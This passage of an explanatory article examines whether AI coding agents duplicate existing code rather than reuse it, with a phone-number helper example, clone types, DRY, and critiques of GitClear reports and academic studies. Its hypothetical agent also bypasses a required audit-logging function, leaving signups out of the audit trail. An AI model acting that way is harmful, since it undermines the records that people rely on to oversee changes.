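# Duplicated logic instead of code reuse in AI-generated code

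## What is duplicated logic, and what would reuse have looked like?

Duplicated logic is code that does the same job as other code in the same program. The usual alternative is reuse, where a programmer writes the logic once, as a function, and calls it wherever it is needed. Researchers studied duplication for decades before language models wrote any code, mainly because a mistake in duplicated logic has to be fixed in every copy. Language models now write a great deal of code, and some of it repeats logic the project already had.

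### One phone number, two functions

Take a company whose repository (the files of a software project, together with their history) has this function in `utils/phone.py`:

```python
import re

def normalize_phone(raw):
    main, _, ext = raw.lower().partition("x")
    digits = re.sub(r"\D", "", main)
    ext = re.sub(r"\D", "", ext)
    if len(digits) == 10:
        digits = "1" + digits
    return "+" + digits + (";ext=" + ext if ext else "")
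```

The function splits off anything after an "x", removes every non-digit character from the rest, puts the American country code in front of a ten-digit number and adds the extension back at the end. It turns `(212) 555-0142 x12` into `+12125550142;ext=12`. Programmers call a small function like this a helper, and they write it once so that other code can call it.

Now a developer asks a coding agent to build a signup form that stores each customer's phone number in a standard format. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a codebase over many steps by itself. The agent builds the form, and in `signup/forms.py` it writes this:

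```python
def clean_phone_number(value):
    digits = "".join(c for c in value if c.isdecimal())
    if len(digits) == 10:
        digits = "1" + digits
    return "+" + digits
```

The two functions return the same string for a number without an extension. Given `(212) 555-0142 x12`, the new one adds the extension to the end of the number and returns `+212555014212`, so a New York number now starts with +212, the country code of Morocco. The agent's tests use a few ordinary numbers, and they pass. The project's older tests also pass, since `utils/phone.py` hasn't changed.

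The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before it joins the codebase. The reviewer sees five readable lines and passing checks, with nothing to prompt a search of `utils/`. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, suspect that such reviewers check whether the code works but not whether it duplicates existing code. They infer this from the mild tone of review comments on agents' pull requests, so it is more a reasonable guess than a finding.

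Here is what reuse would have looked like:

```python
from utils.phone import normalize_phone

phone = normalize_phone(form["phone"])
```

The version that reuses existing code adds no new logic to test or review. It also handles extensions correctly, even if nobody working on the signup form thought about them.

Some months later a customer in London types `0044 20 7946 0018`, with the `00` that people in many countries dial before an international number. Both functions turn this into `+00442079460018`, which is not a valid number. A developer who is working on the customer-support screen traces the bug to the helper and changes its middle lines:

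```python
    if digits.startswith("00"):
        digits = digits[2:]
    elif len(digits) == 10:
        digits = "1" + digits
```

The signup form keeps the old behaviour because its author never connected it to the helper. The same customer now has `+442079460018` in one table and `+00442079460018` in another, and a search for either misses the other. Huang and colleagues warn that a developer may repair the original utility this way and overlook the agent's copy. The problem is much older than agents. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) lists it among the standard drawbacks of duplicated code, noting that copying code copies its bugs and that a change to one copy can cause new bugs if nobody carries it over to the others.

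Someone who notices the problem will want to delete `clean_phone_number` and call the helper instead. That would no longer be a pure refactoring, which changes the structure of code without changing what it does. The two functions handle extensions differently, and now `00` as well, so the swap would change what the form stores, and somebody would have to decide what to do with the numbers already in the table.

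### Reimplementing, bypassing and ignoring house style

The signup function is a reimplementation, which is new code that does what an existing abstraction already does. An abstraction is a shared unit, such as a function, class or module, that other code is meant to call instead of repeating its logic. People who complain that coding tools "ignore the codebase" often mean reimplementation, but they may also mean one of two other things.

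An agent can also fail to reuse code by bypassing a utility that the project expects everyone to use. Suppose all changes to customer details should go through a function `save_contact()`, which writes to the database and records in an audit log who changed what. The agent's signup form writes to the database directly. That may take a single line and need not repeat any logic, but every signup is now missing from the audit log. A tool that looks for similar code would not detect the problem, because the fault is a missing call to `save_contact()`.

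The other is departing from house style, meaning a project's own conventions for naming, structure, error handling and choice of libraries. For example, the agent might start a function's name with `clean_` when every comparable function in the project starts with `normalize_`, or raise an exception for bad input when the project returns an error value. The code can still compute the right answer and make every call it should, but it is harder for the next person to read, and anyone who searches for `normalize_` expecting to see every such function will miss this one.

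A single change can reimplement existing code, bypass a required function, and introduce a bad name. If the company has a written rule that every phone number must pass through `normalize_phone`, then `clean_phone_number` does all three. The distinction matters when reading evidence, because a count of similar code fragments can help measure reimplementation but is almost useless for detecting skipped audit logs or odd names.

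### Four types of clone

Researchers call a piece of code that duplicates another a clone. The term is looser than it sounds. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, point out that the usual definition, two fragments that are similar according to some definition of similarity, began as a joke at a workshop. Most authors do agree on a rough sorting into four types. Two lines from the phone helper will serve as the original:

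```python
digits = re.sub(r"\D", "", main)
if len(digits) == 10: digits = "1" + digits
```

A Type 1 clone is identical except for spacing, layout and comments. Plain copying and pasting produces it.

```python
digits = re.sub( r"\D", "", main )   # digits only
if len(digits) == 10: digits = "1" + digits
```

A Type 2 clone may also differ in names and literal values, as when someone pastes code and renames the variables to fit the new context.

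```python
nums = re.sub(r"\D", "", phone)
if len(nums) == 10: nums = "1" + nums
```

In a Type 3 clone, someone has added, removed or altered whole statements. Here the first line also drops leading zeros:

```python
digits = re.sub(r"\D", "", main).lstrip("0")
if len(digits) == 10: digits = "1" + digits
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job in different code.

```python
kept = [c for c in main if c.isdecimal()]
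digits = "1" * (len(kept) == 10) + "".join(kept)
```

Types 1 to 3 are defined by textual similarity, which does not guarantee that two fragments do the same thing. Changing the `10` to `9` and the `"1"` to `"34"` in the Type 2 example makes the lines handle Spanish phone numbers, but they are still a Type 2 clone of the original.

`clean_phone_number` shares some statements with the helper and lacks others, which suggests a Type 3 clone, but it picks out the digits by a different method, which suggests Type 4. Svajlenko and Roy describe the line between these two types as fuzzy, and researchers disagree about how much similarity either requires. Some definitions of Type 4 would exclude the function because they require identical functionality, and the two functions handle extensions differently. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also note that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide in general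 whether two programs compute the same thing. Researchers who work on detecting Type 4 clones therefore often settle for similar behaviour when the code runs.

According to Svajlenko and Roy, clone detectors also typically ignore code below a minimum length, commonly 6 to 15 lines or 30 to 100 tokens (the words and symbols of the code), because very short matches are mostly noise. The agent's function is five lines long, so a detector with a line minimum in that range would ignore it.

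Huang and colleagues expect agents to produce mostly Type 4 clones, whereas people who copy and paste produce Types 1 and 2. They argue that a language model generates code afresh from probabilities, so it seldom reproduces a function word for word. The argument is plausible and the phone example fits it, but they assume it in their study and did not test it by sorting clones into types. If they are right, a tool that matches text will miss much of the duplication that agents cause.

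### "Don't repeat yourself"

The best-known rule against duplication is "don't repeat yourself", or DRY, from Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas's book *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999). In *Orthogonality and the DRY Principle*, an interview with Hunt and Thomas (Venners, 2003), Thomas explained that "every piece of system knowledge should have one authoritative, unambiguous representation", and that this covers database schemas, test plans and documentation as well as code. He rejected the common reading that no two pieces of code should look alike. If a system has two representations of the same fact, they will probably fall out of step, and even if they don't, someone has to maintain both. Thomas described a client of his who found the large numbers in a web application hard to read and asked for commas in all of them. He had to make only one change, because one piece of code formatted every number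 the system displayed.

In the phone example, the piece of knowledge is how this company writes down a phone number. After the agent's change, the codebase holds that knowledge in two places, and the `00` bug shows that the two have become inconsistent. The Spanish variant looks almost exactly like the American lines, but it records a different fact, so a change to American numbering should not affect it. DRY by itself therefore does not rule out every clone, and some duplication is sensible.

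### What the tool could have known

How surprising `clean_phone_number` is depends a good deal on when a tool wrote it. In 2023 the typical tool was a coding assistant, which suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject. GitHub (2023) reported that the model behind its assistant, Copilot, could process about 6,000 characters at a time. Copilot's first version sent the model text only from the file the programmer was editing. A later version added matching snippets from other open files, and retrieval from the whole codebase was still an experiment. If the programmer didn't have `utils/phone.py` open, the model's input contained nothing about the helper unless one of the included files happened to mention it.

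An agent, by contrast, can request more code as it works. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, until it completes a goal. The program around the model, called the harness, gives the agent its tools, prompt and limits. When the model's output contains a request to search for a word or open a file, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. A search for "phone" would have found the helper. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is still finite, but the model's requests help decide what goes into it. When Anthropic introduced its agent Claude Code in February 2025, it listed searching and reading code among the tool's abilities.

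Developers can also tell an agent about a project's code in advance. Robbes and colleagues describe guidance files, which are files in the repository that the harness automatically adds to the model's context. Developers use them to record conventions, and Anthropic suggests also listing core utility functions, so one line about `normalize_phone` would be enough here.

Developers moved quickly from completion tools to agents. In March 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor with both, had about 2.5 times as many completion users as agent users. Truell (2026), in *The third era of AI software development*, reported that by February 2026 agent users outnumbered completion users two to one. Those are one vendor's figures about its own customers, but broader studies also found substantial agent use. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which drew on a survey of more than 15,000 professional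 developers, 90% were using agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily. Robbes and colleagues looked for traces that agents leave in repositories and estimated that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them by February 2026. Duplicated code from 2023 may look the same as duplicated code from 2026, but the older tool often had no access to the original.

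### Not found, or found and not used?

An agent that wrote `clean_phone_number` either never found `normalize_phone` or found it and wrote its own function anyway. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first an exploration-side gap and the second an execution-side gap. The finished code is the same five lines in both cases, so telling them apart requires the log of what the agent did. Ma and colleagues count an execution-side gap when the agent opened any line of the existing function's body before writing the new code, and the new code still doesn't call that function.

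That test is sensible but a little crude. If an agent opens a long file in which the helper is one of forty functions, it is debatable whether the agent has "found" it. The agent may also have a decent reason not to use the helper, for instance if the signup table has no room for extensions.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If agents mostly fail to find existing code, better search or a larger context window should reduce duplication. If they mostly find it and still write their own, more searching will help little, and the more likely cause is how developers train and instruct the models. A guidance file could help in either case, since it can include both the helper's location and an instruction to use it, so a drop in duplication after a team adds one would not show which explanation was right.

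## What do industry analyses of code changes since 2023 show?

GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing code repositories, has published four reports since January 2024 on how code changes as developers take up AI. The reports use repository history rather than agents' logs, so they can't show whether a tool had found the existing code when it wrote a duplicate. They cover several years and hundreds of millions of changed lines, and newspapers and developers often cite them as evidence that AI has made code more repetitive. The reports show large trends, but it is harder to establish that AI caused them, and some of GitClear's own numbers are evidence against that explanation.

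### How GitClear counts changed lines

GitClear analyzes commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a repository's history. Its report *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) sorts every meaningful changed line into one of six categories: added, deleted, updated, moved, copy/pasted or find/replaced. A line counts as moved when a developer cuts it and pastes it into a new file, or into another function in the same file, changing only the white space in front of it. A line counts as copy/pasted when a single commit puts its exact content into more than one file or function, excluding bare keywords such as `end`. Churn, a separate measure that overlaps with these categories, is the share of lines reverted or substantially revised within two weeks of being written.

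Harding and Kloster treat moved lines as a sign of reuse. Suppose the seven lines of `normalize_phone` were originally in the company's billing code. A developer who also wanted them for the signup form would cut and paste them into `utils/phone.py` and call the function from both places, and GitClear would count seven moved lines.

Much reuse doesn't involve moving code, though. Once the helper is in `utils`, importing and calling it takes two new lines, which GitClear counts as added. GitClear also counts the five new lines of the agent's `clean_phone_number` as added rather than copy/pasted, because the helper entered the repository in a much earlier commit. Neither measure separates reuse from reimplementation in that example. Harding and Kloster acknowledge part of the problem. They suspect that the true volume of copying might be double what they measure, since they look only inside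 single commits.

The count of moved lines could also miss some refactoring by agents. If an agent extracts a shared function but renames a few variables in the process, the renamed lines no longer qualify as moved and could look like ordinary additions and deletions.

### 2020 to 2023: fewer moves, more copies

The January 2024 report covers 153 million changed lines. About two thirds came from private companies that had agreed to share anonymised data, and the rest from open-source projects. These are the shares of all changed lines:

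| Year | Moved | Copy/pasted | Churned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 24.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 20.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 16.9% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

The original table also has a row for 2024, but that row is a forecast because GitClear published the table in January of that year. Harding and Kloster had a GPT-4 assistant fit a quadratic curve to the figures for 2022 and 2023. Infinitely many quadratic curves pass through any two points, so the forecast was little better than a guess. Their appendix includes the assistant's warning that the method can produce large errors.

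Harding and Kloster read the fall in moves, together with the rise in copies, as leaving "little room to doubt" that AI assistants discourage reuse. There is more room than that. A share can fall because its numerator shrinks or because everything else grows, and the report's appendix gives the raw counts needed to tell which happened. Dividing them by the number of committers (people who made at least one commit that year) gives:

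| Lines per committer | 2020 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 711 | 1,043 | +47% |
| Copy/pasted | 150 | 258 | +72% |
| Moved | 453 | 417 | −8% |
| All changes | 1,815 | 2,463 | +36% |

The average committer moved only 8% fewer lines in 2023 than in 2020. Measured from 2021, when moves per committer peaked at 515, the drop was 19%. If everyone had moved exactly as many lines as in 2020, moved lines' share of all changes would still have dropped from 25.0% to 18.1%, because people made more changes of other kinds. Faster growth without more refactoring may still be a problem for a codebase, but it doesn't mean that developers stopped refactoring.

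The evidence for a rise in copying is stronger. Copy/pasted lines grew faster than both changes overall and added lines. For every 100 lines that developers added, they copy/pasted 21 in 2020 and 25 in 2023, a modest increase.

Harding and Kloster also looked at how old code was when developers revised it. Code more than a month old made up 25.5% of revised lines in 2022 and 19.4% in 2023. They suggest that developers before AI may have been more likely to go back to recent work and refine it for reuse. The raw counts fit this explanation poorly, because developers revised about 24 lines more than a month old per committer in both years. The share of older code fell because developers revised more very new code.

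### Was AI the cause?

The early reports don't identify which lines AI wrote. Harding and Kloster compare the trend in churn with the spread of GitHub's Copilot and find a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They had no measurements of Copilot use in these repositories, so they assumed it was 0% in 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. The 30% comes from a survey in which 67% of developers said they were not yet using Copilot or ChatGPT. They also cite a GitHub survey from the same summer in which 92% of American developers at large companies said they used an AI coding tool. With one data point per year, nearly anything that rose over the period will correlate well with churn, including the calendar year, which has a correlation of 0.92.

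The decline in moved lines also doesn't match the timing of AI adoption well. Their share fell by about 17% in 2022 and again in 2023, but Copilot use at least tripled between those years on Harding and Kloster's assumptions, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. If AI assistants were the main reason for the decline, 2023 should have shown a clearly larger drop. Churn fits the AI explanation better, since most of its increase came in 2023.

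Other things also changed in these years. Bowley, in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, points to the large layoffs at technology companies, which could have left fewer people with time for maintenance. GitClear's sample also grew from 497 repositories in 2020 to 1,294 in 2023. If many of the added repositories were young projects, they would have had less old code to rearrange. Nobody has shown that either factor produced the trend, but a comparison of yearly totals can't rule them out.

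### The "eightfold" rise

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million changed lines, written between January 2020 and December 2024. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025), an article in a trade publication for engineering managers, reports the two results that attracted the most attention. In 2024, copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time in GitClear's data, and blocks of five or more lines that duplicated adjacent code became eight times as frequent.

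The eightfold figure is hard to interpret. According to the same article, duplication was ten times its level of two years earlier, while the headline on GitClear's own page for the report is "4x more code cloning". These numbers may compare different years or count different things, so they needn't contradict each other, but they show how much the size of the increase depends on the measure. A block counts only if at least five lines in a row match, so if copied passages became somewhat longer, the number of blocks could jump while the number of copied lines rose much less.

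A block count is also a poor measure of rewritten helpers. `clean_phone_number` shares just two consecutive lines with `normalize_phone`, and the functions are in different folders. If Huang and colleagues are right that agents mostly produce Type 4 clones, which do the same job in different code, GitClear's measures would undercount the duplication agents cause.

Later figures make the decline in moves look more substantial than it did in 2023. LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), a set of slides from GitClear, compares 2022 with 2025:

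| Share of changed lines | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 40.9% | 44.3% |
| Copy/pasted | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Moved | 20.6% | 6.9% |
| Churned | 3.3% | 5.1% |

If developers had moved as many lines in 2025 as in 2022, other changes would have had to grow about three and a half times for the share of moved lines to fall from 20.6% to 6.9%. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports that the median developer's productivity rose 9% over the same three years. GitClear doesn't measure productivity by counting changed lines, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is so wide that developers almost certainly moved fewer lines in 2025 than in 2022. That is decent evidence of a change in how people write software, though it doesn't identify the cause.

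The slides also show why it is risky to join figures from different reports into one series. They give churn in 2022 as 3.3%, whereas Harding and Kloster gave 4.0%, so GitClear must have changed its sample or method in between. Either way, churn of 5.1% in 2025 is well below the 7.1% that GPT-4 forecast for 2024. Moved lines, however, fell further than forecast, to below 10% in 2024 rather than 13.4%.

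### When GitClear measured who used AI

Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, concedes that all of GitClear's earlier data on AI consisted of long-term correlations. For this report he had usage records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. He matched them to 2,172 developer-weeks, each of them one developer's work in one week, at commercial companies between September and December 2025. He then grouped the weeks by how heavily the developer had used AI. This is how regular users compared with non-users:

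| Per week | Regular users, as a multiple of non-users |
|---|---|
| Output (an average of several measures) | 4.2 |
| Copy/pasted lines | 4.1 |
| Churned lines | 9.4 |
| Time colleagues spent reviewing the code | 3.1 |

Regular AI users copy/pasted far more lines than people who used no AI, but their overall output was also far higher, so the two groups copied at about the same rate. If AI tools made each piece of code more repetitive, regular users should have had a higher rate on this measure.

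Harding still argues that language models naturally tend to repeat code. He says that senior engineers are the heaviest users and must be removing the duplicates before anyone else sees them. In an appendix, he suggests that only extra diligence can explain the result. This reasoning assumes that models tend to repeat code, which the data might have tested. His account could still be true, and he offers a way to check it. He expected less experienced developers to let more duplicates through as they took up AI during 2026, so that differences in duplication between groups of users would appear by the end of the year.

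Harding's caution about who uses AI is well founded and applies to every row of the table. Startups tend to adopt AI early, and the median developer at a startup produces 89% more lasting code than the median developer at a large enterprise. People also use AI more in weeks when they have few meetings and a lot to build. When Harding compared regular users with themselves in the same week a year earlier, their output had risen only about 25%, whereas the gap between them and non-users was 320%. Most of that gap seems to come from differences in the people and their circumstances.

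Even if the rate of copying stays constant, higher output leaves more copies to maintain. If AI raises a developer's output by 25% and the rate stays the same, the codebase receives 25% more copied lines. That is much smaller than an eightfold increase, but it may be more realistic for experienced teams in late 2025, at least for literal copying.

Churn is the exception. Non-users churned 9 lines a week and regular users 87, more than twice the increase that their output would predict. But churn is poor evidence of duplication. Harding notes that it has many causes, including product managers who keep changing their minds. Churn also rises when a developer removes a duplicate a few days after writing it and calls the existing helper instead, which is what a maintainer would want.

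### The June 2026 report

GitClear's most recent report, produced with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplicated blocks of five or more lines rose 81%, moved lines fell 70%, and developers revised or removed code untouched for over a year 74% less often, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026).

GitClear also reports a newer measure, functional connectivity, which is how often new commits contain calls to other functions. It fell 35%. It is a closer measure of reuse than the number of moved lines, and it would detect an agent that writes all its logic inline. It is less useful when the agent writes its own helper instead of reusing an existing one, because the signup form makes one call either way, to `normalize_phone` or to `clean_phone_number`.

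The data start in 2023, although LeadDev calls the baseline "pre-AI". GitClear had earlier assumed that 30% of developers were using Copilot or ChatGPT that year, and the share of moved code had already fallen by about a third by then. If AI is responsible for the trend, a 2023 baseline understates its effect because it already includes some of it. The baseline would also hide a decline that began before 2023 for another reason.

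The 81% increase is also hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in the previous year's report. Both figures concern blocks of five or more lines. If both also compared with 2023, duplication would have to have fallen by more than three quarters after 2024. Harding describes no such fall and told LeadDev only that he was encouraged that duplication "didn't increase as much". The two reports must use different baselines or different ways of counting, so neither figure can be treated as an update of the other.

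GitClear found that AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of all commits, which allows a rough test of whether AI explains these changes. If the other three quarters looked just as they did in 2023, and both kinds of commit were the same size, AI-assisted commits would need a little over four times the duplication of 2023 to produce the 81% overall rise, which is possible. But they could not produce the 70% fall in moved lines, because even if they contained no moved lines, the overall share would fall by only 25%. For the share to fall by 70%, the average AI-assisted commit would have to contain no moved lines and be about seven times as large as the others.

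Perhaps AI-assisted commits are that large. Or GitClear may fail to recognise many of them, because a developer who accepts a suggestion in an editor and commits it by hand may leave no trace of the tool. People may also have begun to refactor less even when they work without AI. The headline figures compare years, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Studies that label individual changes as AI-written are better suited to that.

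According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, GitHub received 7.4 billion commits in September 2026, six times as many as a year before, and agents started more than 40% of pull requests. Most of the growth came after April, when the monthly figure was 1.4 billion, so it is too recent to explain GitClear's June results. In future reports, moved lines could fall sharply again as a share of all changes even if human developers refactor as much as ever, because the total number of changes has grown.

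### GitClear's interest in the answer

GitClear sells tools that track copying, churn and moved code, so it benefits when managers worry about these measures. Harding and Kloster end their report by recommending that engineering leaders monitor these trends, and they name GitClear among the tools that can help. GitClear (2025) also posted a list of ways to frame its research, including asking managers to imagine a junior developer pasting thousands of lines into their repository.

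This is a reason to check the figures, and to GitClear's credit, readers can check some of them. The per-committer calculation above is possible only because Harding and Kloster published their raw counts. Harding's January 2026 report was also less favourable to the company's established story than a purely commercial publication would have been, and he wrote in it that GitClear's past findings had leaned towards AI sceptics. The weaknesses in the data would be the same if a university had published them.

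### Ratings of AI-written code

Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) tries to identify AI-written code directly instead of relying on yearly trends. The company trained a classifier on more than 90 style features, such as line length, indentation and the number of blank lines, and reports an accuracy of over 95%. It then rated Java systems it had analysed in the first quarter of 2026 on a five-star scale of maintainability, meaning how easily developers can change a system. The AI-generated code was less maintainable than the human-written code, and good ratings became rarer as systems grew.

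A classifier that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about much of the code it labels as AI-generated, because such code is rare. The company estimates that AI wrote 1.9% of the enterprise code now in production. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of human-written code as AI-generated, about half of the code in that 1.9% would be human work. The company doesn't give the rate of such errors. They would usually make the difference between the two groups look smaller, unless the mislabelled human code is also unusually poor. Comparing the groups directly is also a problem because AI-generated code is nearly all recent and may belong to different kinds of project.

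The Software Improvement Group's finding also covers maintainability as a whole, with no separate figure for duplication, so a low rating might come from repeated logic or from another problem, such as overly complex functions. Like GitClear, the group sells the tool that produced its numbers.

Its most striking example is FastRender, a browser engine of more than three million lines that Cursor's agents wrote in a week and that scored 1.1 out of 5 for maintainability. Claude's C Compiler, which was also written by AI alone, did badly as well. OpenClaw, which people developed together with AI, came much closer to what the company expects of a system that can evolve. The company presents the three as visible reference points and warns that they are not a representative sample.

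## Does AI-written code repeat existing code more than human-written code does?

Several research groups have compared AI-written code with human-written code, or compared projects before and after they adopted AI tools, and their results disagree. One group found nearly twice as much redundancy in agents' pull requests as in people's, another found about half as much duplication in AI-generated code as in human code, and three found no clear change. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group counted as repetition and which human code it used for comparison, but these differences don't explain all of it.

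### Redundancy in agents' pull requests

The main evidence that agents repeat existing code more than people do comes from Huang and colleagues. They studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python framework for building AI agents. Both people and coding agents contribute to it. They compared the functions each request added with all the functions already in the repository. This measures repetition similar to that in the phone example, where `clean_phone_number` repeats code in `utils/`.

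To catch functions that do similar jobs in different code, they used an embedding model, which turns a piece of code into a long list of numbers called a vector. Researchers train such models so that similar pieces of code get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Huang and colleagues define the Max Redundancy Score of a pull request $P$ as

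$$\mathrm{MRS}(P) = \max_{f \in F_{\text{new}}} \left( \max_{g \in F_{\text{base}}} \cos\big(v(f), v(g)\big) \right)$$

where $F_{\text{new}}$ is the set of functions the request adds, $F_{\text{base}}$ is the set of functions the repository already had, and $v(f)$ is the vector for function $f$. The inner maximum finds the closest existing match for each new function, and the outer maximum keeps the highest of those matches. They chose a maximum over an average because one rewritten core utility is enough to cause trouble later.

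Suppose the signup pull request adds `clean_phone_number` and `show_form` to a repository that contains only `normalize_phone` and `save_contact`. Real vectors are much longer, but two invented numbers per function are enough to show the calculation:

- `normalize_phone`: (4, 3)
- `save_contact`: (−3, 4)
- `clean_phone_number`: (3, 4)
- `show_form`: (−5, 0)

All four vectors have length 5, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 25. For the two phone functions, the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96.

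| New function | `normalize_phone` | `save_contact` | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `clean_phone_number` | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| `show_form` | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The request scores 0.96. If the agent had called the helper instead of writing its own, the request would have added only `show_form` and scored 0.60, so a request can score fairly high without any duplication.

In crewAI, agents' pull requests had an average score of 0.2867, which is 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people's. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). Agents scored higher mainly in the range from 0.3 to 0.8. More familiar measures differed little between the two groups. Across a wider set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python repositories, agents added an average of 23.8 lines of code per changed file and people added 23.0.

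### How much the crewAI result can support

Both averages are low. If no request scored below zero, an average of 0.2867 means that at most 36% of agents' requests could have scored 0.8 or more. Huang and colleagues don't set a score above which a function counts as redundant, and they don't report how many high-scoring functions were real duplicates. The range where agents stand out probably includes many functions that are similar but not duplicates. For example, the tests in one project often share a structure even when they check different things, and Huang and colleagues don't mention leaving them out.

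The formula also has no value for the many pull requests that add no function, such as those that correct a line or update the documentation, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they handled these. Suppose they scored them as zero, and every request that did add a function scored 0.60, whoever wrote it. The published averages would then appear if 48% of agents' requests and 26% of people's requests added a function. In that case agents would write new functions more often than people, but wouldn't repeat code any more than people do when writing one. An average of 0.15 is surprisingly low for the closest match in a whole repository, which makes it more plausible that the figures include a lot of zeros.

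The size of pull requests could also affect the score. Only the closest match counts, so a request with twenty new functions has more chances of a close match than a request with one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed 37,623 pull requests from AIDev, the public collection that Huang and colleagues also drew on. The median request changed 52 lines for people, between 61 and 96 for four of the agents, and 495 for Claude Code. Those figures cover thousands of repositories, so the pattern in crewAI may differ, but Huang and colleagues don't report adjusting for size.

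Their data come from one repository, so the result could also depend on which agents contribute to it. Kraishan found that agents can differ from each other more than they differ from people, though he measured reverts, not duplication. Within 90 days, projects reverted 6.1% of the merged requests from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, compared with 11.5% of people's. If agents vary as much in how often they repeat code, we can learn little about the others from a repository that mostly uses one of them.

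Huang and colleagues used the tool PyRef to remove functions that had only been moved or renamed, because these look new in a repository's history. They checked ten results by hand, but even if all ten were correct, the tool could still be wrong in about a quarter of cases. These errors could make the gap between people and agents look too small, because if people move functions more often, missed moves would raise their scores more than agents'.

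The crewAI result is therefore suggestive. Its advantage over the other comparisons is that it measures similarity of purpose, and not just of text, between new functions and existing code.

### Reviewers' reactions

Huang and colleagues also tested whether reviewers reacted worse to agents' work. They took the wider set of 3,858 requests, left out comments by bots, and used a language model that recognises emotions to score each remaining comment for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality. Most comments were neutral for both groups. Agents' requests received relatively more neutral, joyful and sad comments, while people's requests received more comments showing anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

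Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers have a blind spot for redundancy, but tone is a poor test of that. A reviewer who notices the duplicate phone function will probably write something neutral like "please call `normalize_phone` here". A better test would be whether reviewers of the most redundant requests asked for the duplicates to be removed, which the paper doesn't report. The emotion model was also trained on general English, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may misclassify technical discussion. Reviewers may be missing duplicates, or they may just be less inclined to get angry with a program.

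### Less copying in code that developers credited to AI

AI-written code repeats existing code less than human-written code does when repetition is measured as copied text. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for code whose developers had credited an AI tool in a comment, such as "generated by ChatGPT". Their search ran to the end of 2025. They removed comments that mentioned AI for other reasons, then identified the function or file each remaining comment referred to. They checked 100 functions and 100 files by hand and found that the comment did describe 87 of the functions and 98 of the files as AI-generated.

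For comparison, they took human code from the same repository and in the same language. It had to date from before the first commit that credited AI, and from a period when the project's size was stable. They looked in the same directory first and then further away, and preferred code within 20% of the AI code's length. Where they could, they found two human samples for each AI sample. They then ran jscpd, a tool that detects copied and pasted code:

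| Measure | AI-generated code | Earlier human code |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 14.29% | 27.57% |
| Lines duplicated across files | 13.22% | 26.62% |
| Clones per file | 0.504 | 0.448 |

Almost all of the difference comes from copying between files. The AI-generated files had slightly more clones each but a much smaller share of duplicated lines, so their clones were presumably shorter. Mao and colleagues sometimes call duplication across files "reuse", but these figures don't count code reused by importing a shared helper.

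With two human samples for every AI sample, the human code had more opportunities to match itself. This could seriously bias the comparison, since two files of similar length from one directory are quite likely to be near-copies of each other. Mao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the first human sample in each case. Human code still had more duplication across files, but they don't say how much more.

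Their concern about the number of samples also suggests that jscpd compared the human samples with each other and the AI samples with each other, instead of comparing each sample with its whole repository. If so, an AI-generated function that duplicated a human-written helper would not count as a duplicate, because the two would be in separate groups. Mao and colleagues would then have measured how much each kind of code repeats itself, not how often AI repeats code already in the project.

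Because the study relies on code that developers labelled as AI-generated, it is also weak evidence about agents that decide for themselves which functions to write. Most of the code it found came from general-purpose models, above all ChatGPT. Typically, a developer asked a chatbot for a function, read the answer, pasted it into the project and credited the source. That developer may have known the codebase well, and may have asked for help precisely because the project had nothing suitable. Mao and colleagues suggest that AI-generated and human code looked so similar on most of their other measures because developers reviewed and revised the AI-generated code.

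### Projects that adopted Cursor or coding agents

Another approach measures duplication in whole projects as they adopt AI, rather than in individual functions. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub repositories that adopted the code editor Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It used the first commit of a Cursor configuration file as the date of adoption.

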